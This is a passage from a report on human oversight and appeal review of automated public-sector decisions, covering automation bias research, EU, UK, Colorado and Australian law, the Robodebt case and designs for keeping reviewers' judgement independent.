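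CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The fine therefore gives little guidance on how much human involvement would have been enough. The Dutch authority's deputy chair said a human should "first" have reviewed the decisions, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). An appeal after the suspension would not have met that standard, and the driver would already have lost income.

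Uber has appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, reports that Uber says people are now involved in these decisions and drivers can challenge them. In a collective claim published on Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, drivers' representatives allege that Uber also breaches Article 22 by setting pay and allocating rides without human involvement.

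### The AI Act names automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

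High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and when to reclaim them. They also include systems that help courts research facts and law, so the Act could cover an AI summary written for a judge hearing an appeal.

Luke Baker, the Australian review officer, already distrusted the debts he was reviewing, so awareness of automation bias would not have helped him. The power to reverse the output is more relevant to his position, but a manager can formally leave that power in place and still discourage staff from using it.

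The EU AI Act would probably not have covered Robodebt. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and Robodebt's method of dividing a year's pay by 26 fortnights is such a rule. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't have this exclusion, because it applies to automated processing of any kind.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when they are affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that this right, unlike the one in Article 22 of the GDPR, applies even where a human was involved in the decision. The explanation could help someone write a better appeal, but Article 86 does not require anyone to hear that appeal.

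It might not have helped the Dutch parents much either. Because the risk model only selected applications for checking, the tax authority could have argued that it based its decision on the missing receipts and not on the score.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 14 and 26, now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those deciding benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product safety law.

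Article 86, which gives people the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter from the postponed sections. According to FPF (2026), a timeline from the Future of Privacy Forum, the amendments kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, except for provisions with their own dates. On that reading, people can already ask for explanations. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them is in one of the postponed sections. An organisation could therefore argue that it does not have to give explanations until December 2027, and it is unclear whether a court would agree.

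### Britain's move from prohibition to challenge

On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. British organisations may now make most significant decisions without human involvement if they offer safeguards afterwards. They must inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

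The change makes the appeal reviewer much more important. The old rule required organisations to involve a human in every significant decision unless an exception applied, whereas the new one requires this only for people who ask. In the earlier hypothetical example of 10,000 decisions, 300 of the 500 people with wrong decisions never appealed, so a right to human intervention on request would not have helped them.

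Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and requires anyone applying this test to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. That definition applies to the original decision, whereas Article 22C, which covers the later challenge, refers only to "human intervention". A court might well read "meaningful" into Article 22C, since intervention that has no effect would offer little protection, but the text does not settle the point. Ministers can also make regulations under Article 22D that settle whether particular arrangements count as meaningful involvement.

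Under the Information Commissioner's guidance on AI and data protection, reviewers must not routinely apply the system's recommendation. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and they should weigh the recommendation against all the available data and any additional factors. If they usually agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the organisation may have to treat the decisions as solely automated.

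That last point helps solve the problem of proof. A 1% override rate, like the Polish job centres', would give the regulator a reason to ask for records of how clerks reached their decisions, even though it would not show that they were wrong to agree with the algorithm.

### Colorado's presumption about scores

Colorado's SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state adopted rules under it in November 2026. The rules presume that a score mattered if the person who made the decision saw it. They also provide for human reconsideration.

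Colorado's presumption addresses a recurring problem in the research on automation bias. A hiring manager who has seen a low score may sincerely believe that it made no difference, and a rejected applicant cannot prove otherwise. In Europe, the manager's involvement could take the decision outside Article 22. Colorado's presumption makes it harder for an employer to escape its duties by pointing to the manager's involvement.

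A right to reconsideration is of limited use to someone who does not know what to dispute. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on an October draft of the Colorado rules, Kerry Thornhill gives the example of an employer who tells an applicant that it considered "employment information". The employer actually rejected the applicant because its records showed four months of relevant experience and it required twelve. An applicant who knew this could check the record or argue that another job should have counted.

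Thornhill proposed specific reasons of this kind, protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending, and records made at the time of what the reviewer considered. Such records would be especially useful because a reviewer who is later asked to justify a decision can easily find reasons that had not occurred to them when they made it.

California's SB 947 (2026) concerns first decisions at work. It addresses employers who rely only on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone.

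### The attorney with four minutes

Nearly all of these tests require the reviewer to have authority, competence and information, but few require enough time. The attorneys who reviewed default judgments in Los Angeles could have met all three requirements even though they had only about four minutes for each file.

The AI Act requires that overseers get "necessary support", which could include enough time, though the Act does not say so. Hennis, who writes for a training company, treats time as part of the reviewer's capacity, along with training and the standing to disagree with the system in front of a manager. A regulator could check how long reviewers spend on each appeal without knowing anything about psychology. An employee who closes 80 appeals in a day cannot have considered all the relevant data in each.

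### Automation bias in an English court

A person who loses an appeal in England could also seek judicial review, under principles much older than this legislation. Kazim and Tomlinson suggest three possible grounds: a fettered discretion, a failure to consider something relevant and a breach of the duty to inquire. Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, adds improper delegation. Philip Sales is a justice of the UK Supreme Court, but *AI and Public Law* was a lecture to government lawyers, so it is not legally binding.

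An official who has discretion may follow a policy but must remain willing to listen to someone whose case is unusual. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a company wanted to extract gravel from farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. A reviewer who upholds every benefit decision in which the program reports an address match is in much the same position as the housing minister, because the program has in effect made the decision.

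Sales suggests that using a system could be lawful if the official can show that they exercised meaningful rather than token oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. This is very close to the European regulators' test, and it puts the burden of proof on the official.

Improper delegation means letting someone else exercise a power that parliament gave to a particular person. Courts have long allowed officials to decide on a minister's behalf, but Sales warns against assuming that this extends to machines. Improper delegation would be hard to argue in a British benefits case, though, because social security legislation has expressly allowed computers to make decisions since 1998.

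The duty to inquire, which comes from a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, requires a decision-maker to take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need. This ground best fits evidential dependence, because a reviewer who sees only "address match" and never asks for the bank record behind it may not have taken reasonable steps. However, courts normally let the decision-maker judge how much inquiry is enough, and intervene only if that judgement was unreasonable. Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, discusses a recent ruling that suggests a more demanding duty in some decisions to detain migrants. A court might extend this approach to appeals that concern a family's only income. Sales would also use the duty to make an authority check a system for risk of bias before choosing it.

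None of these grounds deals well with the strong form of automation bias, in which the reviewer considers the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. A reviewer who writes that she read the tenancy agreement but found the bank data more convincing has exercised her discretion, considered what was relevant and made inquiries. English judges generally leave the weight of evidence to the decision-maker unless the result is irrational. The woman appealing the decision would do better at a tribunal, which can simply disagree with the reviewer about the evidence.

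Some claimants would not need to mention automation bias. As Kazim and Tomlinson observe, a person can show that an official overlooked a relevant fact without explaining why. A case is much harder if it depends on showing that officials have come to rely too much on a program. Kazim and Tomlinson expect such reliance to be subtle and to develop over time, and officials will rarely admit to it. The best evidence would be statistics showing that officials hardly ever depart from the system's prompts, but the government may not collect or publish them. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* considers whether the duty to inquire could require public bodies to collect information about how their systems perform.

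The normal procedure of judicial review makes this worse. Judges seldom hear witnesses or order an authority to hand over documents, and a claimant usually has at most three months to bring a case. Sales proposes that courts extend that limit more readily for automated decisions, and that authorities be required to explain their systems before a claim begins. He also suggests that where there are signs of a systemic problem, courts could shift the burden to the authority, which would have to explain how the system works and what results it produces.

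Even so, he is wary of challenges based on a general risk of unfairness. In a 2021 case, the Supreme Court warned against asking judges to carry out statistical exercises to decide whether such a risk is acceptable. So even a claimant who could prove that a department's reviewers upheld 40% of wrong decisions might struggle to have the review process declared unlawful.

In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by never properly investigating whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The force used the software to search crowds for people on a watchlist, and an officer looked at each match before anyone acted on it. The court held that the officer's check did not make up for the failure to investigate, partly because people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

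The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, has since taken on a project about automated decisions in the public sector, according to Local Government Lawyer.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of risk assessment in the United States. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some emphasised the human's discretion to override the algorithm, and some required the human's involvement to be meaningful.

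Green argues that all three approaches fail because, according to most research, people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. The experiments described earlier had more mixed results, but they support his doubt that people will catch the right errors.

His second argument follows from the first. If a government may use a doubtful algorithm only because a human oversees it, and the human cannot correct it, the policy justifies using the algorithm without making it safer. It also lets the agency and the supplier shift blame to the caseworker, who can be held responsible for approving a wrong score despite having neither chosen the system nor had any way to test it.

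In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court treated the judge's discretion as a reason to accept a risk score calculated by a secret method. Eric Loomis had objected to the judge's use of the score at his sentencing, partly because the company that produced it did not disclose how it worked. The court allowed such scores as long as they did not determine the sentence and judges received written warnings about the scores' limits. The court did not require anyone to show that judges could tell a bad score from a good one.

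Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. It would then have to publish this justification, and could use the algorithm only after public review and democratic approval. If an algorithm is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, the agency should not use it, even with human oversight. Green does not want governments to stop using algorithms entirely, or to abandon human oversight and leave the decisions to algorithms.

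His definition of human oversight covers judgement exercised when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. Appeals come later and usually contain an objection, so his evidence applies to them less directly. His argument about legitimacy may apply just as strongly, because an agency can defend a bad system by saying that anyone unhappy with the result can appeal.

Even an imperfect review right helps the people who use it. In the earlier calculation, a reviewer who read only a quarter of the files still corrected 45 of 200 wrong decisions. Sales similarly says that humans must stay in the loop as "safety-valves" to produce fair results in some individual cases, especially in welfare and social housing. A family that gets its rent money back benefits even if the system that stopped the payments doesn't change.

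Robodebt supports both sides. Most people who appealed would have been worse off without the tribunal, but the department used the rulings that went its way, so appeals also helped to legitimise an unlawful scheme.

The two positions conflict only if the right to review counts as a reason to allow the system. A legislature could require an agency to justify its algorithm on the assumption that nobody will correct it, and also give everyone a right of appeal. Some useful systems might fail that standard. An agency might reasonably reply that a fraud check with a 5% error rate is tolerable only when a competent person investigates each alert. Under Green's approach, the agency could make this argument only if it produced evidence that the investigators catch the errors.

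Approval in advance also has weaknesses, because it depends on what the agency discloses, and Robodebt showed that officials may mislead those who examine a scheme. The tribunal members who rejected income averaging did not need an honest account from the department, because they could see that the applicant's payslips did not match the debt.

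## Tests of ways to keep a reviewer's judgement independent

Laws on human review give little guidance on the order in which a reviewer should read a file or what they should write down. Researchers have tested several methods to keep people from simply deferring to a machine or a colleague. These methods address only psychological deference, and most participants were doctors, students or online workers rather than appeal reviewers.

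### Recording a judgement first

One method is to show the reviewer the system's output only after they have recorded their own judgement. The reviewer can then compare the two, and anyone who checks the file later can see whether the reviewer changed their mind.

Agudo and colleagues tested whether people are less influenced by an AI's errors if they judge a case before seeing its assessment. In their first experiment, 150 people each judged three simulated defendants from witness statements, and a supposed AI system got the third one wrong. Among those who judged the third defendant before seeing the AI's assessment, 66.2% reached the verdict that the statements supported, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. But the people who judged first then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or modify it. At that point only 43.2% gave the right answer, compared with 34.2%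 of those who had started with the assessment, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, the advantage of judging first again disappeared once people saw the AI's errors.

Few of these people adopted the AI's answer. In the first experiment, 25 of the 150 did so, while 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt, which matched neither the AI's answer nor the evidence. An appeal reviewer could compromise in the same way by halving a debt that the claimant does not owe.

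Experts had the opposite problem in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022). Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI tool's results alongside the image, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. Those eight revised only about 5% of the findings on which they had disagreed with the AI.

On the findings where experts usually agree, the radiologists who judged first were more accurate than the others when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 90% and 91%, and the study was too small to establish differences of this size. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but individual speeds varied too much to rule out that the extra step slowed the radiologists down.

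A reviewer who has recorded a provisional finding may therefore abandon a correct view or cling to a wrong one. Requiring reasons for a change should discourage reviewers from abandoning correct views, but it may encourage them to keep wrong ones, since keeping the original finding is less work. Asking for reasons whenever the finding and the output disagree, whichever one the reviewer follows, would avoid that. The reviewer also needs time to form a real view. Beck and colleagues cite research in which anchoring increased when people had little time to decide, and a reviewer with six minutes may write a provisional finding without having formed a view.

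### Hiding the earlier verdict

A good test of full blind review used verdicts from people rather than machines. In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore and colleagues, 2022), 149 specialists each diagnosed 18 skin biopsies. At least a year later they read the same slides again, some with another specialist's diagnosis attached. That diagnosis was always more or less severe than the reader's own earlier one.

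Dermatopathologists who saw a more severe earlier diagnosis were 1.52 times as likely to raise the severity of their own as those who saw none, and those who saw a milder one were 1.38 times as likely to lower it. The earlier diagnoses drew some of them away from correct answers, and the pattern was similar among those who had described themselves as "not at all influenced" by such information. A reviewer's sincere assurance that a risk score made no difference is therefore weak evidence that it made none. Most of the dermatopathologists still preferred to see the earlier diagnosis. According to Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022), the researchers recommended hiding first opinions from anyone who is supposed to give an independent second one.

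An agency cannot hide as much from the reviewer in an appeal. The reviewer knows from the appeal itself that the decision went against the claimant, and her letter probably repeats the accusation. The agency can still withhold the label, the confidence score and the first official's reasoning. Elmore's readers in the control group did not know what anyone else had concluded, so their results do not show how much it would help to hide only these details.

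### Revealing information in a fixed order

Forensic laboratories cannot hide everything from a fingerprint examiner, who has to see both prints to compare them. Linear sequential unmasking therefore has the examiner study the print from the crime scene and record its features before looking at the suspect's print. An examiner who sees the suspect's clear print first may "find" its features in a blurred print from the crime scene.

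*Biased and Biasing*, an article on errors in criminal investigations, cites the case of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whom the FBI wrongly linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. An official investigation found that circular reasoning had contributed to the error, and the FBI's laboratory then put more emphasis on working in one direction.

An expanded version of the method covers whole case files. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should see only what is relevant to their task, starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the disputed document before seeing samples of the suspect's handwriting.

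In the benefit case, the reviewer would see the dated bank record and the tenancy agreement before anybody's account of what happened, including the claimant's own letter, which can also shape how a reviewer reads the records. The program's label would come last because it is a conclusion rather than a record. The main drawback is that somebody else has to sort the file and may hold back too much. The firearms study described earlier supports keeping the first examiner's conclusion from the second, but it did not compare different orders of evidence, so the best order for an appeal is still a matter of judgement.

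### Prompts that force deliberation

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick judgement and makes a person think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, participants had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then update their answer.

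When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, 64% of the people who had seen its suggestion from the start followed it, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. The share who picked the right ingredient was 8% without forcing and 27% with it. But people who worked without AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The three designs did not differ detectably, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over a half-minute delay.

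Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. On average, the designs also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than people who do not. Both findings are reasons to expect busy reviewers to treat a forced step as a formality.

A later experiment with a language model offers weaker support. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for office tasks, with errors planted in three of the five. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

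People who identified assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who considered "what if" questions, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. In one of the paper's adjusted analyses, the assumptions group had lower odds of accurate feedback than the control group, which conflicts with the paper's raw figures. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, although the group that considered them accepted the most faulty drafts. An agency that chose prompts by asking staff which ones they liked could easily choose badly.

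A prompt to write down the program's assumptions would at least suit the benefit case. One assumption is that a man lives at the address his bank has for him, and a reviewer who wrote that down would probably notice that people often forget to tell their bank when they move.

### Accountability for accuracy

Online workers have little reason to read carefully, which may explain part of the over-reliance in these experiments. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Studies in which experts did tasks close to their own jobs found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive to check the AI's advice is a large part of the cause.

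Holding people accountable for their decisions might give them an incentive to judge independently. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among participants they held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed similar demands on airline pilots in a simulator, performance did not change significantly. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, whichever group they were in. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

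The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. An appeal reviewer who writes reasons only at the end could likewise cite evidence missing from the file, which is another argument for taking notes while reading.

What the reviewer has to answer for also matters. The Robodebt officers answered to managers who insisted that the system was lawful, and that kind of accountability makes it safer for a reviewer to defer to the system. An officer who expected an outsider to check whether upheld debts were correct would have had a different incentive. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of accountability.

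### Training, warnings and deliberate errors

Telling people to check a machine seems to achieve little unless they learn how it misleads people. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a flight simulation in which 144 students worked alone or in pairs with an automated aid. The aid gave six wrong instructions, all of which the students could have caught by checking reliable instruments.

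| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Students could verify the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| Students must verify them | 3.31 |
| Students learned about automation bias and must verify | 2.59 |

Only the lesson about automation bias made a significant difference. Putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no effect, and neither did adding a second crew member. Even the best-trained group followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. The lesson did not reduce omission errors, in which the students missed events that the aid had not announced. Similar training might therefore help a reviewer reject the "undeclared couple" label without helping them notice that the claimant qualifies for a carer's payment.

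Warnings about a particular system's accuracy may be more effective. Zerilli and colleagues report emerging evidence from simulated trials that telling judges about the relatively low accuracy of risk scores can counteract some automation bias. But in the European hiring and lending experiment, the warning about discrimination did not make participants more sceptical. An effective warning could also make reviewers too sceptical, as it might have with the Los Angeles caseworkers.

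Trainers can also include deliberate system errors, so that reviewers experience failures as well as hear about them. Beck and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. This suggests that trainers should show failures early. Beck's own participants behaved no differently after three early errors, but nobody pointed the errors out to them. Trainers should probably point out and explain each error, because even experts may not learn from experience alone. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

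### Confidence scores and explanations

One way to tell reviewers when to be careful is to show them the AI's confidence. In Buçinca's experiment, a message giving the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure made no detectable difference. In Fogliato's, radiologists saw a percentage for every finding, plus a red triangle if it reached 60%. Those who saw the AI's results from the start reported 20% of the findings scored just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who made their own judgement before seeing the AI's results reported 25% and 40%. Since they rarely changed their answers, their smaller gap mostly reflects real differences between the X-rays. The triangle seems to have caused much of the extra gap in the other group, although a score of 61% means almost the same as one of 59%.

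In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants thought a face looked more like a criminal's when the software showed a higher match score, even though the researchers had assigned the scores at random. An agency that shows reviewers "94% match" should at least be able to say how often matches with that score are wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues argue that explanations often fail to help people spot faulty reasoning because evaluating each one takes effort. In their view, people instead form a general impression of the system's competence, which improves merely because an explanation is present. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

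An explanation can also be accurate without revealing the error. Buçinca's simulated AI went wrong by failing to recognise an ingredient in the photograph. It then gave carbohydrate and flavour figures for replacing a different ingredient. Those figures might be correct, and only looking at the plate would expose the mistake. Similarly, "surname, postcode and account number all agree" may accurately describe how the program found its match, but it has no bearing on whether the man moved out.

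Explanations are more useful when they make the output easier to check. The same medical education review finds that people defer more when an output is hard to verify. This supports the design of the Los Angeles court tool, which linked its recommendations to quotations on the original pages, although the trial did not test the quotations separately. Ghosh and colleagues also cite research in which contrastive explanations, which compare the AI's answer with a plausible alternative, reduced over-reliance. For the address match, such an explanation would show the reviewer that the bank record fits a man who lives there and one who left without updating his details equally well.

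### When hiding an accurate output causes errors

The main objection to blind review is that the system may be better than the reviewer. In another of Skitka's NASA experiments, students with the automated aid responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for students without it. But of the six events the aid failed to announce, aided students missed an average of 2.44 and unaided students 0.18. Buçinca's participants also did better with AI, getting both the ingredient and its replacement right in about a third of questions, compared with 17% without it.

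Whether hiding the algorithm's output helps depends on how often that output is wrong in the cases the reviewer sees. The AI in Buçinca's study was wrong on 25% of questions, while 51% of the 390 imaginary appeals concerned wrong decisions. The last column of this table shows the share of people in Buçinca's study who picked the right ingredient to remove, reweighted to match the error rate in the appeals.

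| How people worked | AI wrong in 25% of cases | AI wrong in 51% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 44% |
| AI's suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 39% |
| AI's suggestion with a forcing design | 57% | 47% |

Showing the output immediately goes from a clear benefit to a slight harm. Forcing designs do about as well as any other design in both columns, which supports showing the output late rather than never. The estimate is rough and assumes that people would behave the same way with a less reliable AI. Choosing ingredients is also a very different task from deciding whether two people are a couple.

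People do not always benefit from seeing a good output. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In a later trial on treatment decisions, summarised in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, a model improved physicians' performance, but they did no better than the model alone.

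These trials could support letting an accurate system decide without a human, but the physicians in the 2024 trial had no information about the case beyond what the model was given. Many appeal reviewers do have such information.

### Output as evidence and a method in dispute

Some outputs contain evidence that the reviewer cannot get elsewhere. A fraud system might detect that 40 claims came from one device, which no single claimant's papers would reveal. The reviewer should see such a result before making a final decision, along with how often similar results have been wrong.

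Other outputs only restate evidence the reviewer already has. The program derives the "address match" label from the bank record, so a reviewer who has read the record and treats the label as further evidence counts the same fact twice.

When an appellant disputes the method, the algorithm's output cannot help settle the dispute. The kitchen hand's Robodebt of $2,325.18 was not evidence that the department could lawfully divide a year's pay by 26, and even a long record of accurate debts would not have made the method lawful. His reviewer needed early access to the calculation, the payslips and the Social Security Act. Blind review would have done harm if it had hidden the calculation along with the total. In this kind of appeal, the agency should show the reviewer the method from the start but hold back the result.

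### One appeal from grounds to final reasons

The sequence below applies these methods together to the case of the woman whom the department ordered to repay £4,300. Each part has some support from other kinds of work, but the combination is untested in appeals. The sequence requires a clerk who prepares the file and takes no part in the decision.

1. The clerk turns her grounds of appeal into neutral questions, such as "Did anyone live with the claimant as a partner in these months?" If she disputes the matching method itself, the clerk also supplies a description of it now.
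2. The clerk gives the reviewer the source records, including the dated bank record and the tenancy agreement, and holds back the label, the confidence score and the first official's reasons.
3. The reviewer reads her letter, speaks to her and asks for anything missing, such as the date on which the bank last confirmed the man's address.
4. The reviewer searches the file for entitlements that nobody has raised. This is a separate step because training on automation bias did not reduce omission errors.
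5. The reviewer writes and dates a provisional finding on each question, with the evidence for it and a note of what would change it.
6. The clerk discloses the program's output, how the program works, its known error rate and the first official's reasons. The reviewer writes down what the output assumes and whether that holds in this case.
7. The reviewer makes a final finding. If it differs from the provisional one, the reasons must identify the fact or legal point that changed it. If the reviewer keeps a finding that the output contradicts, the reasons must explain why the output is wrong or adds nothing.

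Suppose the reviewer provisionally finds that the man moved out a year earlier and that the woman qualifies for the carer's payment. The clerk then reveals the label "probably an undeclared couple" and its score of 94. The label is based entirely on the bank record that the reviewer has already considered, so the reviewer keeps the finding and cancels the debt.

Suppose the disclosed papers also include a loan application from six months ago, in which the man gave the woman's address and called her his partner. This new evidence could justify a different finding, but she must have a chance to answer it first. She might show that he used the old address because his bank still had it, and that he lied about the relationship to get the loan. If the reviewer still cannot decide between her account and the application, a third person could decide, as Agudo and colleagues recommend when a human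 and an AI disagree.

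## Designing an appeals body and measuring its independence

The reading order above helps the claimant only if the clerk can obtain the records and the reviewer is free to act on them. It will not help if the bank never noted when it last confirmed the man's address, or if reviewers must treat a score of 94 as proof under their guidance. Whoever designs the appeals body has to solve those problems. Researchers have tested the remedies much less than they have tested blind review or training, so most of the evidence comes from schemes that went wrong.

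### Separation and the power to reject a method

Internal reviewers work under the agency's guidance, so when that guidance tells them to defer to the algorithm, the obvious remedy is an appeals body outside the agency. The best evidence for this remedy comes from Robodebt, where tribunal members usually rejected income averaging in cases where internal reviewers had accepted it. But this is not a controlled comparison, and researchers do not appear to have given the same appeals to reviewers inside and outside an agency.

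Dutch district judges were independent of the tax authority but followed a precedent that favoured it, so separation was not enough. An outside body also needs the power to reject the system's method, and its members need to feel safe using that power. Carney lost his place on the Australian tribunal in the year he first ruled against Robodebt, although the Royal Commission found too little evidence to connect the two events.

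That tribunal's successor, the Administrative Review Tribunal, chooses its members differently. According to its *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025), a statute now requires a merit-based assessment of every candidate, which the old law did not. But members still serve limited terms, and the government decides whether to reappoint them. It reappointed five in November 2026 (Carolino, *Geoffrey Nettle, Thomas Wood join Administrative Review Council*, 2026).

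### Missing records and the burden of proof

Giving reviewers access to the source data and the system's rules directly addresses evidential dependence. This access is necessary but probably not sufficient, since the online workers in Beck's study missed many errors even with the source tables in front of them.

Sometimes the records do not exist. Matthew Chaplin received youth allowance, an Australian benefit, while working irregular shifts at a grocery store in 2014 and 2015. He reported his pay after tax but should have reported it before tax. Data matching with the tax office exposed the difference in 2019, and he received a bill for $911.98.

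The rules counted pay in the fortnight in which it was "first earned, derived or received". Chaplin supplied all his payslips, but they showed only his weekly hours, not which days he had worked. His employer had no record of the days either. His working weeks often straddled two benefit fortnights, so nobody could tell in which fortnight he had earned some of the money.

*Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts* (Rudge and O'Donovan, 2026) explains that Australian administrative decisions carry no formal burden of proof unless a statute creates one. In a social security debt case, Chaplin argued that the department could not count his income at all if it could not establish when he had earned it. One of three Federal Court judges agreed that officials should not demand a debt unless they are satisfied that the person was overpaid by that amount. The other two thought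 parliament could not have intended the loss of records to benefit someone who had under-reported his pay.

Rudge and O'Donovan think the majority misapplied a principle from a 1722 case, in which a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and a goldsmith wrongfully kept its stones. The court drew inferences in the boy's favour because the goldsmith had caused the lack of evidence. They argue that the government was more like the goldsmith in Chaplin's case, because it had the power to collect the missing information at the time and did not use it. Chaplin's misreporting was not the reason the dates were missing.

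The High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026) summarises the unanimous ruling against Chaplin on 17 June 2026. For benefit periods before 7 December 2020, if officials know that someone received income but cannot establish when the person earned it, they must count it in the period in which it arrived. The ruling does not validate Robodebt's averages, which did not show when anyone was paid. It does show that a burden of proof protects an appellant only when the missing fact matters to the decision. On the High Court's reading, officials did not need to know when Chaplin earned the money.

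A legislature could require an agency to prove every debt with records from the period the debt covers. This rule would have protected the kitchen hand in the Robodebt example. It would also let some people keep money they were not entitled to, and no study seems to have measured this trade-off.

### Time for each case and help for appellants

Evidence on whether reviewers catch more errors when they have more time is mostly indirect. The Los Angeles attorneys who had four minutes for each file missed serious defects, but no experiment tested whether they would have found more with longer.

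Official targets usually limit how long appellants wait but don't limit reviewers' workloads. The Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper* reports that Services Australia aims to finish at least 70% of internal reviews within 49 days, but has no statutory deadline. National Legal Aid (2025) has proposed a limit of 90 days. A deadline without extra staff could make reviews worse. Ten reviewers who each work 1,500 hours a year can spend three hours on each of 5,000 appeals. If they must finish 7,500 to meet a deadline, they have two hours for each.

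The new tribunal handles these cases quickly, with a median of 10 weeks for social security compared with 63 weeks for its whole caseload, according to early figures for 2026–27 (Administrative Review Tribunal, 2026). It refuses most requests for more time, even when both sides agree, unless there is a good reason. Speed matters to someone who is short of money, but ten weeks may not be long enough to get old payslips from a former employer.

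Help for appellants could reduce evidential dependence, because an adviser knows which documents to look for. Social security applicants were the group least likely to have a lawyer at Australia's old tribunal. The new tribunal has an agreement with the Victorian Bar for free legal assistance, according to Lawyers Weekly.

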